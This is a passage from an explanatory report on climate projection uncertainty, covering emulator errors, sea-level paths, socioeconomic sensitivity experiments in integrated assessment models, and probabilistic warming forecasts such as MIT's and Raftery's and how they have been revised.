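Re-dating also requires a temperature path for the new scenario, usually from a simple climate model. Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2021), in *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, show how this can go wrong. They fitted three-layer energy balance models to runs in which 16 large climate models respond to a sudden quadrupling of CO2. They then ran these simple models with the forcing for the historical period and RCP4.5, and compared the temperatures with those of the large models.

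About 95% of the errors should have been within two standard deviations, but the temperature errors stayed above six. The simple models' error bars were too narrow, so these errors were not necessarily large in degrees. Some of the worst came from volcanic eruptions that the forcing data left out. All the models also shared a bias that grew over the historical period, which Sansom and colleagues attribute to processes such as melting ice, whose effect changes with the scenario. Adding a correction to the forcing, learned from the large models, helped, but fitting the simple models to all the scenarios at once didn't, because the resulting settings fitted none of the scenarios well.

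*Errors in simple climate model emulations of past and future global temperature* reports that a two-layer model imitating CMIP6 models could be wrong by more than 0.5 °C in a given year. In some periods, its errors for greenhouse gases and aerosols cancelled, which made it look more accurate than it was. If an error of 0.5 °C persisted, it would move the date of reaching 3 °C by nearly 20 years at a warming rate of 0.27 °C per decade. That is almost as much as switching from RCP8.5 to High moved it in the example.

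The emulator behind Hausfather's figures should do better because it has to match several kinds of evidence rather than just one experiment. Full model runs of the new scenarios will help check its results.

### Sea level depends on the whole path

Sea level is the clearest case where a warming level is the wrong label. Ice sheets and the deep ocean take centuries or longer to respond, so the sea keeps rising after temperature has stopped. In the last warm period between ice ages, about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, the world was only 0.5–1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, but *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) reports that the sea was probably several metres higher than today. (CO2 was at about its pre-industrial level, so that warmth had another cause and isn't an exact guide to the future.)

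As a rough approximation, suppose the sea rises each year in proportion to that year's warming, and that warming grows from 1.4 °C in 2025 to 3 °C in 2065 under RCP8.5 or in 2090 under High. By the time warming reaches 3 °C, the sea has risen about 60% more since 2025 under High than under RCP8.5, because it has had 25 more years to rise. In any given year, though, the rise since 2025 is smaller under High, by around 14% in 2065 and 23% in 2100. Under this rule, an old RCP8.5 sea-level projection for 2065 needs less correction if it is still used for 2065 than if it is moved to 2090, when High reaches the same temperature.

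A better solution is to recalculate the results. Perrette and Mengel (2025) combine tide gauges, satellite data and knowledge of what drives sea level into a method that gives local sea-level rise for any global temperature path. Very rapid ice loss is harder to recalculate. The high-end curve in the IPCC's *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900* shows the 83rd percentile of SSP5-8.5 projections that include unlikely but damaging ice-sheet processes. Dropping the scenario removes some of the warming behind that curve, but we can't infer from that how the ice would behave at 3 °C.

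Old sea-level projections have done well so far. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which summarises work by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and others, reports that in 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the actual rise was 9. But the projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, the other contributions must have been more than 1 centimetre too high, which partly cancelled the ice-sheet error, much as errors partly cancelled in the early temperature projections.

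Regional sea-level projections have also matched observations well. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo) filtered out most natural variability and found that observations agreed with projections, within the 90% range, over 96% of the ocean. This is weak evidence about 2100, however. *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations* (Wang, Church and colleagues, 2021) could check the IPCC's more recent projections only against 2007 to 2018, and notes that trends are hard to detect over so short a period. The scenarios had also barely diverged by 2018.

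### People and incomes can't be re-dated

Many impact studies took more than the climate from the dropped scenario. The number of people harmed by heat depends on three things:

harm = hazard × people exposed × vulnerability

Researchers can move the hazard, which is the heat itself, to a new date within the limits above. But the number of people in the area and their vulnerability, which depends on things like air conditioning and health care, come from the social storyline and apply to a particular year. Between 2065 and 2090, for example, people would have 25 more years to have children, move to cities and get richer. If incomes grew 2% a year, they would be 64% higher by 2090.

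The storyline has also changed, from SSP5 to SSP3, which has about twice as many people in 2100 and much lower incomes. Van Vuuren and colleagues preferred SSP3 for High partly because adapting is so difficult in it, which makes it more interesting for impact research. If a third of the world's people faced dangerous heat at a given warming level, that would be about 2.4 billion people under SSP5 in 2100 and 4.8 billion under SSP3, where people could afford much less protection. An estimate of deaths based on SSP5 could therefore be too low for High even at the same temperature.

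How much of a study can be reused depends on what its authors published. A finding that a crop yields 10% less at 3 °C, with unchanged farming methods, can be applied to another scenario. A count of additional hungry people can be reused only if the authors also give the yields, population and incomes behind it, so that others can replace the population and incomes. Damage estimates in dollars have the same problem, and stating them as a share of GDP only partly avoids it, since a richer economy has different things to lose.

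The designers of the new scenarios encourage researchers to combine climate runs with different social pathways, but some pairs fit badly. For example, a climate run that assumes huge new forests to absorb CO2 is a poor match for a society that needs the same land for food. The forests also affect local heat.

Even a well-matched pair of climate and socioeconomic projections leaves out the effect of climate damage on incomes. The IPCC notes that the scenarios in its sixth assessment also left this out. Studies using SSP5-8.5 therefore calculated the harm from more than 4 °C of warming while assuming that incomes had grown as if climate change did no damage.

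## Model experiments that change one input at a time

Population, income and technology change together, so it is hard to tell from past forecast errors how much each one matters. In a model, researchers can change one assumption, keep the rest and rerun the projection for the century. *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues, 2017) uses this method with six integrated assessment models, including IMAGE, the model used for the Medium scenario.

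Each team started from SSP2, the middle storyline. It then replaced SSP2's assumptions with those of SSP1, a richer and more sustainable world, or SSP3, a poorer world of rival nations. Marangoni and colleagues sorted the assumptions into five groups: population, income per person, energy intensity, fossil fuel supply and low-carbon technology. They measured total CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry for 2010–2050 and for 2050–2090.

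The teams replaced each of the five groups by itself, then left that group unchanged and replaced the other four together. Including SSP2 and the two complete storylines, this took 23 runs per model, compared with the 63 needed to test every combination.

### How inputs combine

The runs that leave out one input are needed because the inputs' effects don't add up. Suppose emissions are 100 units. They would rise to 150 if only income were 50% higher, and fall to 60 if only energy intensity were 40% lower. If both changed, the effects would multiply and emissions would fall to 90 (100 × 1.5 × 0.6). Someone who tested one input at a time and added the effects, +50 and −40, would expect emissions to rise to 110.

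The difference of 20 units is the interaction effect. Higher income adds 50 units in the original economy, but only 30 (from 60 to 90) in one that already uses energy efficiently. Marangoni and colleagues call the 50 an individual effect and the 30, which includes the interaction, a total effect. Similarly, in their models, SSP1's higher incomes raised emissions up to 2050 by 8% when nothing else changed, but by only 5% alongside SSP1's other assumptions.

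This kind of interaction comes from multiplying percentages, and it disappears if one adds growth rates instead, as in the earlier worked example. Other interactions are harder to remove. Suppose power companies build whichever plant is cheaper, and electricity costs 60 dollars per megawatt-hour from coal and 90 from solar. If solar alone falls to 70, or coal alone rises to 75, the companies still build coal plants. If both happen, they switch to solar. Someone who tested only one change at a time would conclude that neither cost matters.

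### Income and energy intensity matter most

The table gives the median total effect across the six models, as a percentage change in emissions from SSP2, with no climate policy.

| Assumption replaced | SSP1, 2010–2050 | SSP1, 2050–2090 | SSP3, 2010–2050 | SSP3, 2050–2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy intensity | −10 | −21 | +9 | +24 |
| Income per person | +5 | +12 | −9 | −44 |
| Fossil fuel supply | −2 | −5 | +4 | +17 |
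| Low-carbon technology | −2 | −4 | +2 | +4 |
| Population | −1 | −5 | 0 | +1 |
| All five | −12 | −27 | +13 | +10 |

(The rows don't add up to the last one, because each interaction counts towards every input involved and because medians don't add.)

Energy intensity and income have the largest effects in every column, and this remained true when the teams added a carbon price. Their effects work in opposite directions because the storylines pair higher incomes with more efficient energy use. After 2050, SSP3's low incomes alone cut emissions by 44%, but the complete storyline raises them by 10%. On a path of 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, the 44% cut would reduce warming by about 0.3 °C over 40 years, and the 10% rise would add 0.07 °C. Comparing complete scenarios therefore understates the effect a wrong income figure could have by itself.

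The models agree much less on the size of these effects. The 44% reduction is the median of results that range from 35% to 86%. It may also be too large, because the teams kept energy use per unit of GDP at the same level whenever they kept the energy intensity assumption. The SRES argued that slower growth also delays the adoption of efficient equipment, which would make the reduction smaller, but the experiments exclude this effect.

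Low-carbon technology ranks surprisingly low, given that cheap renewables later helped to discredit the highest emissions scenario. But the ranking depends on how much the storylines differ. If they all underestimated solar power, as model projections for the 2010s did, replacing one with another would show little about the effect of a much faster fall in costs. When Marangoni and colleagues adjusted for the size of each change, technology and fossil fuel supply became more important.

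Population ranks low partly because the storylines' population paths diverge slowly, and partly because SSP3 has faster growth in developing countries but slower growth in industrialised ones, where people emit more.

### Equal steps in each input

In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues changed each input in equal steps instead of relying on storylines. They used six models, including FUND, which Tol had used to study exchange rates. Each team kept its own baseline and raised or lowered the annual growth rates of population and income per person by 0.5 or 1 percentage point until 2100. They also varied equilibrium climate sensitivity by up to 3 °C in either direction. Five values for each of the three inputs gave 125 combinations.

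They then fitted an equation with squared terms and interactions to each model's results. Each equation reproduced more than 99.5% of the variation in temperature. This let them test a million sets of inputs without rerunning the models.

To rank the inputs, they also needed to know how wrong each was likely to be. They surveyed 13 economists about income growth and got a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year. They used 0.22 points for population growth, based on work by demographers at IIASA. They then widened each input's range by half and measured how much the range of outcomes widened. The table shows the results per 1% of widening.

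| Input with a 1% wider range | Range of CO2 emissions in 2100 | Range of temperature in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Income growth | 1.12% wider | 0.57% wider |
| Climate sensitivity | No change | 0.39% wider |
| Population growth | 0.10% wider | 0.05% wider |

Uncertainty about income growth therefore affects temperature in 2100 more than uncertainty about climate sensitivity does, which fits the earlier arithmetic. If income grows about 0.85 percentage points a year faster than assumed, the extra warming is as large as that from a climate sensitivity at the top of its likely range, and the 13 economists' standard deviation for growth is larger than 0.85 points. Climate sensitivity would matter more only if that standard deviation were below roughly 0.9 points, which would require a good deal more confidence about long-run growth than these economists have.

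Population ranks last because demographers are more confident in their forecasts than economists are, not because emissions barely respond to it. The standard deviation for population growth is about a fifth of the one for income growth, and an input's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its standard deviation. If a percentage point of growth in either had the same effect on warming, population would contribute about 1/26 as much variance as income. It actually contributes roughly 1/12 as much, so a point of population growth probably adds at least as much warming as a point of income growth.

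Marangoni and colleagues, by contrast, found that population affected their models' results less than other inputs did. Where the added people live may explain the difference. Most of the teams working with Gillingham raised population growth equally in every region, including rich ones, while SSP3 adds people mainly in poor countries.

The economists' range was wider than expected, so the 125 runs reached only up to its 83rd percentile, and Gillingham and colleagues had to extrapolate beyond that. In a check with one model, DICE, the equation overestimated warming at extremely high growth because the simulated economy ran out of fossil fuels. The researchers had also hoped to include energy technology, but couldn't find a measure that was comprehensive enough and worked in all six models, so the ranking omits the kind of assumption that turned out most wrong in RCP8.5.

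### How old people are and where they live

Most of these experiments treat population as a single number per region. *Global demographic trends and future carbon emissions* (O'Neill, Dalton and colleagues, 2010) also examines ageing and urbanisation. Its nine-region model distinguishes households by age, size and whether they are urban or rural. According to the blog New Security Beat, the paper takes most of its assumptions about growth and technology from the SRES scenarios A2 and B2 and replaces only the population path.

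Researchers found that slower population growth could provide 16–29% of the emissions cuts thought necessary by 2050 to avoid dangerous climate change. O'Neill (2010), in *New Research on Population and Climate*, puts these savings at 5–9 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2050 and 18–40 billion in the long term. If annual savings rise evenly from the 2050 figure to the long-term figure in 2100, they reduce warming by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 °C.

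That is far more than the 0.07 °C estimated earlier for a 10% change in population, mainly because the population change here is much larger. The range is probably wide because of another interaction between assumptions. A2 relies more heavily on fossil fuels than B2, so the same reduction in population avoids more CO2 in A2.

Ageing can lower emissions by up to 20% in some industrialised countries, and urbanisation can raise them by up to 25% in some developing ones. NCAR's *Population trends* (2010) explains that both effects work largely through the economy. Older people work less, which slows growth, while city dwellers tend to be more productive and consume more. O'Neill estimates that in 2100 ageing would reduce global emissions by 4–7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and urbanisation would increase them by 4–15 billion.

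A forecast with the right total population could therefore still get emissions wrong if its assumptions about people's ages or where they live were inaccurate. Much of that error would appear in the Kaya identity as an error in income per person.

### Changing all the inputs at once

With enough computing time, researchers can vary every input in every run, then work out which ones mattered. Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues did this with RICE50+, an open-source model derived from Nordhaus's work, in *Global sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models with multivariate outputs* (2025). They drew population, income and emissions from published sets of a thousand or more projections each, and chose ranges for the other inputs, such as the cost of cutting emissions.

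To score an input, the researchers sort the runs by its value, divide them into equal groups, and compare the emissions paths in each group with those in all the runs. The score is 0 if the input has no connection with emissions and 1 if it determines them completely. One batch of runs is enough to score every input, whereas a brute-force calculation with ten inputs and samples of 100 would need 100,000 runs.

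The comparison covers the whole distribution of results, which matters because an input can change the spread without changing the average. Chiani and colleagues give the example Y = X₁ × X₂ + X₃, where X₁ averages zero. Fixing X₂ leaves the average of Y unchanged, so a standard test based on averages gives X₂ a score of zero, even though X₂ determines how strongly X₁ affects Y.

The RICE50+ ranking only partly agrees with the older ones. When the model balances the cost of cutting emissions against climate damage, the most important inputs are CO2 per unit of GDP and the cost of the cuts. Income is not among the leading inputs. CO2 per unit of GDP is energy intensity multiplied by carbon intensity, so this result overlaps with the energy intensity result of Marangoni and colleagues. One likely reason for the differences is that RICE50+ calculates how far to cut emissions, so the cost of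 cutting them has a large effect. Marangoni and colleagues' experiments had either no climate policy or a fixed carbon price.

When Chiani and colleagues required warming to stay below 2 °C, the climate's sensitivity became the most important input for emissions. A more sensitive climate reaches that limit with less CO2, so people have to emit less. Gillingham and colleagues set no such limit, and in their runs climate sensitivity had no measurable effect on emissions. The importance of an input therefore depends partly on the policy in the scenario.

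### Different societies with similar results

Morris, Reilly and colleagues (2022), in *Representing Socio‐Economic Uncertainty in Human System Models*, worked in the opposite direction, from outcomes back to inputs. They ran a model of the world economy hundreds of times, drawing random values for inputs including population growth, productivity, energy efficiency, fossil fuel supply and the cost of new energy technologies. They then looked for a common storyline among runs with a given level of economic growth, but found that many different combinations of inputs could produce it. Many patterns of energy use were also compatible with the same climate outcome.

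A forecaster who gets GDP in 2100 right may still be wrong about how it came about. The same is true of emissions. For example, modelling teams could build the CMIP7 High scenario from either the poor, divided world of SSP3 or the rich, fossil-fuelled world of SSP5. SSP3 has about twice as many people in 2100, so each person in SSP5 must emit about twice as much for total emissions to match. If people in SSP5 were ten times as rich, their economy would emit about a fifth as much CO2 per dollar as SSP3's.

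This match would be stronger evidence if the teams had worked without a target. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked for emissions "as high as plausible", so the teams had a reason to choose energy assumptions that led to a similar result. Even so, a temperature projection for High doesn't depend on which of these societies comes about, as long as emissions are similar.

### What the models have in common

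Agreement between models is a poor measure of how wrong a forecast might be, because comparing models can't reveal errors they all share. The six models used by Gillingham and colleagues gave about 3.75 to 4.25 °C of warming in 2100 when each team used its own baseline. Gillingham and colleagues suspect the results are close because modellers have compared and revised their baselines over the years. The standard deviation between the models' average results was 0.26 °C, compared with a total of 0.95 °C when the three uncertain inputs were included.

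The models all assume smooth growth, and the experiments raise or lower it by the same amount every year. Gillingham and colleagues considered adding a global recession but dropped the idea because it had essentially no impact. That is reasonable for a single recession followed by a recovery, but the experiments don't show whether a century of repeated crises would produce the same emissions as a century of slow, steady growth with the same final income. York's finding that emissions fall less easily than they rise suggests that it might not.

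Many models also leave out climate damage to the economy. Three of the six in the Gillingham study omitted it, and the CMIP7 scenarios exclude it deliberately. Woodard, Davis and Randerson (2019), in *Economic carbon cycle feedbacks may offset additional warming from natural feedbacks*, estimated how much difference this damage could make. They started with RCP8.5 emissions and let warming change each Kaya factor, using a simple carbon cycle model.

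In the central case, climate damage lowers world GDP in 2100 by 22%, and the lost income reduces total fossil emissions by 14%. Heat also makes fossil-fuel power plants less efficient, which raises carbon intensity slightly. With both effects included, the world warms by 0.32 °C less. This roughly cancels the 0.30 °C of extra warming that occurs because land and oceans absorb less CO2 as they heat up.

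The size of the effect depends almost entirely on how much warming harms the economy. With the highest damage estimate, GDP is 61% lower and the feedback reduces warming by 0.82 °C. With the lowest, taken from the DICE model, GDP is 6% lower and the feedback adds 0.01 °C, because the loss of efficiency raises emissions more than the loss of income lowers them. Woodard and colleagues note that an earlier analysis with another model found a 4.7% reduction in emissions. Their own central estimate may be too high, because in the Kaya identity emissions fall in proportion to income. Emissions would fall by less if poorer economies kept inefficient equipment for longer.

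This feedback also makes errors in physics harder to separate from errors in economic assumptions. If the climate is more sensitive than a forecaster expects, the extra damage lowers income and emissions, so part of the mistake about physics looks like a mistake about growth. The effect should be smaller in the Medium scenario than in RCP8.5. In the central case, emissions fall by about 3% for each degree of warming. At Medium's 2.9 °C of warming, that would avoid around 250 billion tonnes of CO2 and reduce warming by about 0.1 °C.

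## Putting probabilities on the inputs and on the climate

Estimating probabilities for the temperature in 2100, rather than a figure for one scenario, requires judging how uncertain every step of the forecast is, as Gillingham and colleagues did for three inputs. Working out why existing projections differ is easier, but it doesn't give probabilities.

### Why projections differ

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) analysed 45 projections from 15 climate models, each run with three of the SRES scenarios. Projections for the same decade differ because the scenarios have different emissions, the models respond differently to the same forcing, and every run has natural ups and downs that would occur even without emissions.

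To separate these, Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve to each run from 1950 to 2099. They then calculated three variances, a variance being the average squared distance from the mean:

- S, for scenarios: average all the models within each scenario, then take the variance between the scenarios.
- M, for models: take the variance between the models' smooth curves within one scenario, then average over the scenarios.
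- I, for internal (natural) variability: take the variance of each run around its own smooth curve, then average over the models.

The total is T = S + M + I, and the scenarios' share of the uncertainty is S ÷ T. Adding the three terms assumes that they don't interact. They do somewhat, because models differ more when emissions are high, but Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) note in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* that a version with interactions gives similar results.

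Hawkins and Sutton found that the choice of scenario contributes very little to temperature uncertainty for about the first 30 years. In the first decade, natural variability accounts for 40–60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models matter most almost everywhere. By the ninth, the choice of scenario matters most over much of the globe, though differences between models still matter more at high latitudes.

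Lehner and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models. The table gives their shares for local temperature, averaged over the globe. The last column is the share left after the other two.

| Decade | Models | Scenarios | Differences between models | Natural variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | CMIP5 | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| 2015–2024 | CMIP6 | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP5 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
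| 2045–2054 | CMIP6 | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP5 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP6 | 54% | 45% | 1% |

In CMIP5, about two thirds of the uncertainty for the middle of the century comes from the scenarios, whereas in CMIP6 about two thirds comes from the climate models. One reason is that the CMIP6 models vary more in their sensitivity. The other is only a difference in start dates, since the CMIP5 scenarios begin to diverge in 2006 and the CMIP6 scenarios in 2015, which gives the older set nine more years to spread out.

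In most places, by contrast, the choice of scenario matters little for local rainfall throughout the century, because models disagree so much and rainfall varies so much naturally. For winter precipitation near Seattle, natural variability still makes up over 70% of the uncertainty at the end of the century. A wrong assumption about population or income would do little damage to such a forecast, but only because the forecast is already so uncertain.

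Lehner and colleagues also checked the smooth-curve method using seven models, each run 16 to 100 times from different starting conditions. The method can misclassify natural variability as a difference between models. This error was generally below 20% of the total for global averages but reached 50% in some regions, so the shares for a single region are rough.

### Dropping a scenario changes the shares

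The scenarios' share depends on which scenarios researchers choose to run. Lehner and colleagues used four for CMIP6, including SSP5-8.5, which the scenario designers have since judged implausible. The IPCC's best estimates of warming in 2081–2100 for those four are 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 and 4.4 °C, with a variance of 0.95. Removing SSP5-8.5 lowers the variance by 43%, to 0.54.

If the models and natural variability contribute as much uncertainty as before, the scenarios' late-century share drops from 54% to about 40%. The actual drop would be a little smaller, because Lehner and colleagues measured the differences between models under SSP5-8.5, and models differ less when they warm less.

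Dropping the scenario was based on evidence about energy costs and emissions, but the share can also change without any new evidence about future emissions. Adding a second 2.7 °C scenario to the remaining three lowers the variance by another quarter.

The calculation gives every scenario the same weight, as if all were equally likely. Lehner and colleagues stress that the average of the scenarios is no more likely than any one of them. The shares therefore describe only a collection of model runs. To estimate how wrong a forecast might be, researchers need probabilities for the inputs.

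### How uncertain is economic growth?

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) report the survey of economists that Gillingham and colleagues used. The median forecast was for world income per person to grow by 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1%, people in 2100 would be 6.5 times as rich as in 2010. They would be 2.4 times as rich if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 17 times as rich if it were one higher. If the distribution is roughly normal, there is about a one-in-three chance that growth falls outside that range.

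Christensen and colleagues estimated a greater than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations in 2100 would exceed those in RCP8.5. Eight years later, the scenario designers judged the chance of emissions even close to RCP8.5 to be negligible. The survey's income forecasts may still be right, because exceeding RCP8.5 also requires the economy to keep emitting a lot of CO2 per dollar as it grows, and cheap solar power has made that much less likely. A wide range for income therefore doesn't justify an equally wide range for emissions.

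### Forecasts that sample every input

Raftery and colleagues (2017), mostly statisticians and climate scientists at the University of Washington, used 50 years of data for individual countries to put probabilities on future population, GDP per person and CO2 per dollar of GDP, the three factors in their version of the Kaya identity. They then calculated the resulting warming. The median was 3.2 °C by 2100, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 4.9 °C, according to Lab Manager's *Earth Likely to Warm More Than 2 Degrees This Century*. CO2 per dollar of GDP had the largest effect on emissions.

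Liu and Raftery updated the forecast in 2021 with newer data. The median fell to 2.8 °C and the 90% range narrowed to 2.1–3.9 °C. They put the chance of staying below 2 °C at 5% on current trends, and at 26% if every country met its Paris Agreement pledge and kept cutting emissions at the same rate after 2030.

This approach avoids guessing what governments will do, but it assumes that the future will depart from past trends about as much as the past did. The original data ended around 2010, just before most of the fall in solar costs.

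In *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, Moore and colleagues (2022) modelled policy itself, using a climate model in which social conditions lead to policy and policy changes social conditions. They ran the model 100,000 times with different settings and sorted the resulting paths into five groups. The groups' average warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 °C, and the largest group, with nearly half the runs, averaged 2.3 °C. The most important inputs included public perceptions of climate change, the cost of cutting emissions and how readily political institutions respond to public opinion. Researchers have much less data on these than on population or GDP, so the resulting probabilities depend heavily on how the model represents politics.

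Rennert and colleagues (2022) combined statistics with expert judgment to estimate the damage from each tonne of CO2. They took population from a statistical model, adjusted a statistical projection of economic growth using a survey of economists, and asked another panel of experts how emissions would develop at different rates of growth. This panel was meant to account for future climate policy. The average estimate was $185 per tonne, with a 90% range of $44 to $413. That range also covers uncertainty about how much harm warming does, so it shows little about uncertainty in emissions alone.

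Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have the most detailed model of the economy in this group. *A Consistent Framework for Uncertainty in Coupled Human-Earth System Models* (Morris, Sokolov and colleagues, 2021) sets more than 150 probability distributions for inputs such as regional growth, population, energy efficiency, fossil fuel resources and technology costs. Other distributions cover climate sensitivity, the heat that oceans absorb and the cooling effect of aerosols.

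They drew 400 sets of inputs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into 400 equally likely slices and uses each slice exactly once, in random combinations. This covers the unlikely ends of every distribution with far fewer runs than purely random draws would need.

Morris and colleagues did not assign probabilities to climate policies. They ran the same 400 sets of inputs under several policy cases and reported the results for each case separately. The table compares two of these cases with the other forecasts.

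| Forecast | Climate policy | Median warming late this century | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, reference case | No Paris pledges, but more renewables | 3.5 °C | 2.8–4.3 °C |
| Raftery and colleagues | Past trends continue | 3.2 °C | 2.0–4.9 °C |
| Morris and colleagues, pledges case | Countries meet their 2030 pledges and then maintain them | 3.1 °C | 2.4–3.8 °C |
| Liu and Raftery | Past trends continue | 2.8 °C | 2.1–3.9 °C |
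| Moore and colleagues | Responds to opinion, costs and politics | 2.3 °C (average of the largest group) | 1.8–3.6 °C (group averages) |

The central estimates are lower in forecasts that allow for more climate policy, so much of the disagreement seems to be about what governments will do. That is also the input with the weakest basis for a probability. The older forecasts also had less evidence of cheap clean energy.

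A small change in the median can greatly change the odds of extreme warming. In the MIT reference case, 14% of runs exceed 4 °C, but none of the 400 runs do in the pledges case, whose median is only 0.4 °C lower. The real drop in risk is probably smaller. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their range for warming per tonne is narrower than the IPCC's, and Hausfather gives the Medium scenario, which has a lower median than the pledges case, about a 3% chance of exceeding 4 °C.

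### Less than the sum of the parts

A later paper, *Quantifying both socioeconomic and climate uncertainty in coupled human–Earth systems analysis* (Morris, Sokolov and colleagues, 2025), reports that the combined effect of economic and climate uncertainty is "less than additive." This is because very high or very low warming usually requires emissions and climate sensitivity to both be extreme in the same direction. A run with very high emissions is more likely to have an average climate sensitivity than a very high one, and sometimes has a low one that offsets the effect of the extra emissions.

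If two sources of uncertainty are independent, their variances add up but their ranges do not. The ranges combine roughly like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined range ≈ √(economic range² + climate range²)

An earlier MIT forecast, *Probabilistic Forecast for 21st Century Climate Based on Uncertainties in Emissions* (Sokolov, Stone and colleagues, 2009), varied the emissions alone, the climate alone and then both. *Corrigendum* (Sokolov, Stone and colleagues, 2010) gives the corrected results. The 90% range for warming was 2.6 °C wide when only emissions varied and 3.2 °C wide when only the climate did. When both varied, it was 3.9 °C wide, close to the 4.1 °C given by the triangle rule and well below the 5.8 °C given by simple addition.

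The smaller source of uncertainty therefore adds little to the total. If the economic range is half as wide as the climate range, including it widens the combined range by only 12%. Morris and colleagues (2025) found that economic inputs account for most of the uncertainty in forcing, but that climate inputs contribute more than twice as much as economic ones to the uncertainty in temperature, unless policy fixes emissions in advance.

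Errors in economic assumptions can still distort the results. The triangle rule applies to errors that could be in either direction. If forecasters overestimate growth in every run, as the baseline scenarios did after 2005, all the results shift upwards and the sampling doesn't offset the shift.

The finding also conflicts with the ranking by Gillingham and colleagues, in which income growth mattered more than climate sensitivity. The main reason is probably that the two groups allowed for different ranges of growth. In the 2021 MIT reference case, world GDP grows by 2.66% a year from 2020 to 2050, with a 90% range of 2.36 to 2.96%. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 percentage points, a sixth of that in the economists' survey. The gap is more striking because the MIT figure covers only 30 years, and average growth usually varies more over shorter periods.

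MIT's range is so narrow partly because its model has many regions, and slow growth in one may be offset by fast growth in another. But growth forecasts for different countries can be too high or too low together. The IMF forecasts behind the SSPs, for example, were too high for every region. The survey range may be too wide, since it reflects the opinions of only 13 economists, but MIT's standard deviation of 0.18 points looks too small given how far past growth projections have missed. With a range between the two, economic uncertainty would probably matter considerably more than Morris and colleagues found.

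### How MIT's forecasts have changed

All these ranges measure how much model runs differ from one another. Hawkins and Sutton warn that this spread is not the same as forecast error, and that in weather forecasting the two are rarely related in a simple way. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but MIT has revised its forecast often enough to show whether its earlier ranges allowed for what its researchers later learned.

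The first version, published by Webster and colleagues in 2003, gave a median warming of 2.4 °C without climate policy, with a 95% range of 1.0 to 4.9 °C. In 2009 the median rose to 5.1 °C, just above the top of that range. Sokolov and colleagues give two main reasons. They had started to account for volcanic eruptions, which cooled the world in the late twentieth century. If the world warmed as much as it did despite that cooling, the climate must be more sensitive than they had thought. They had also adopted a new method for projecting GDP, which eliminated many scenarios with low emissions.

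By 2021 the median forecast for the reference case had dropped to 3.5 °C relative to 1861–1880, which is 2.2 °C below the 2009 median of 5.7 °C on the same baseline. To find out why, the MIT team ran the new climate model with the old emissions and got 4.0 °C. The new climate model therefore accounts for 1.7 °C of the drop and the new emissions for the other 0.5 °C.

The emissions fell because of slower growth (especially in China), cheaper low-carbon energy and government support for renewables. The new climate settings used observations up to 2010 instead of 1995. The choice of ocean data had already mattered in 2009, when a different set of warming measurements would have lowered the median from 5.1 to 4.1 °C.

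The share of the drop attributed to the climate model rather than to emissions depends partly on which the team changed first. The same emissions caused about 1.4 times as much warming in the old model (5.7 ÷ 4.0), so if the team had changed emissions first, the emissions change would have accounted for roughly 0.7 °C. The climate model accounts for most of the drop either way.

The new median of 3.5 °C, relative to 1861–1880, is well below the 2009 forecast's 90% range. The corrected 2009 figures give a range of 3.5 to 7.4 °C and a median of 5.1 °C, but they use an earlier baseline. Relative to 1861–1880, the 2009 median is 5.7 °C, about 0.6 °C higher. Adding that difference to the range gives about 4.1 to 8.0 °C.

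The same figures show that the old forecast's range for economic inputs was wide enough to cover the later revision, but its range for the climate was too narrow. When only the climate varied, the old range was about 4.4 to 7.6 °C on the later basis. The new climate model with the old emissions gives 4.0 °C, which is outside that range. When only emissions varied, the old range was about 4.5 to 7.2 °C. Changing only the emissions would have lowered the old median to about 5.0 °C, which is inside that range.

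This is one team's record, and the 2021 median may be wrong too. The two reference cases also differ, since the later one includes support for renewables. Still, a good 90% range should rarely exclude the team's updated best estimate, and MIT's ranges did so twice in a row. Liu and Raftery's revised median of 2.8 °C was well within the earlier range of 2.0 to 4.9 °C, but they had only a few years of new data.

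Revisions cause similar problems for banks. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios for stress-testing banks. *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?* (Pui, Werner and colleagues, 2026) compares 254 variables across four releases, five pathways and three integrated assessment models. It concludes that changes between releases, in both the starting data and the models' calibration, are a major source of uncertainty. A bank that uses only the latest release can see how results differ between scenarios and models, but not how much the next release might change those results.

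### Keeping only scenarios that match recent data

Roger Pielke Jr., Matthew Burgess and Justin Ritchie tried a simpler method in 2022. They discarded every scenario in the IPCC's database whose emissions growth didn't fit the evidence. *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke 2026) describes the method and updates the results.

For each scenario, they calculated how fast CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry grow between 2005 and 2050. They compared this rate with observed emissions and with the International Energy Agency's projections to 2050, and kept scenarios within 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points a year of the benchmark. A difference of 0.3 points a year adds up to about 14% over 45 years, so a scenario's emissions in 2050 have to be fairly close to the benchmark.

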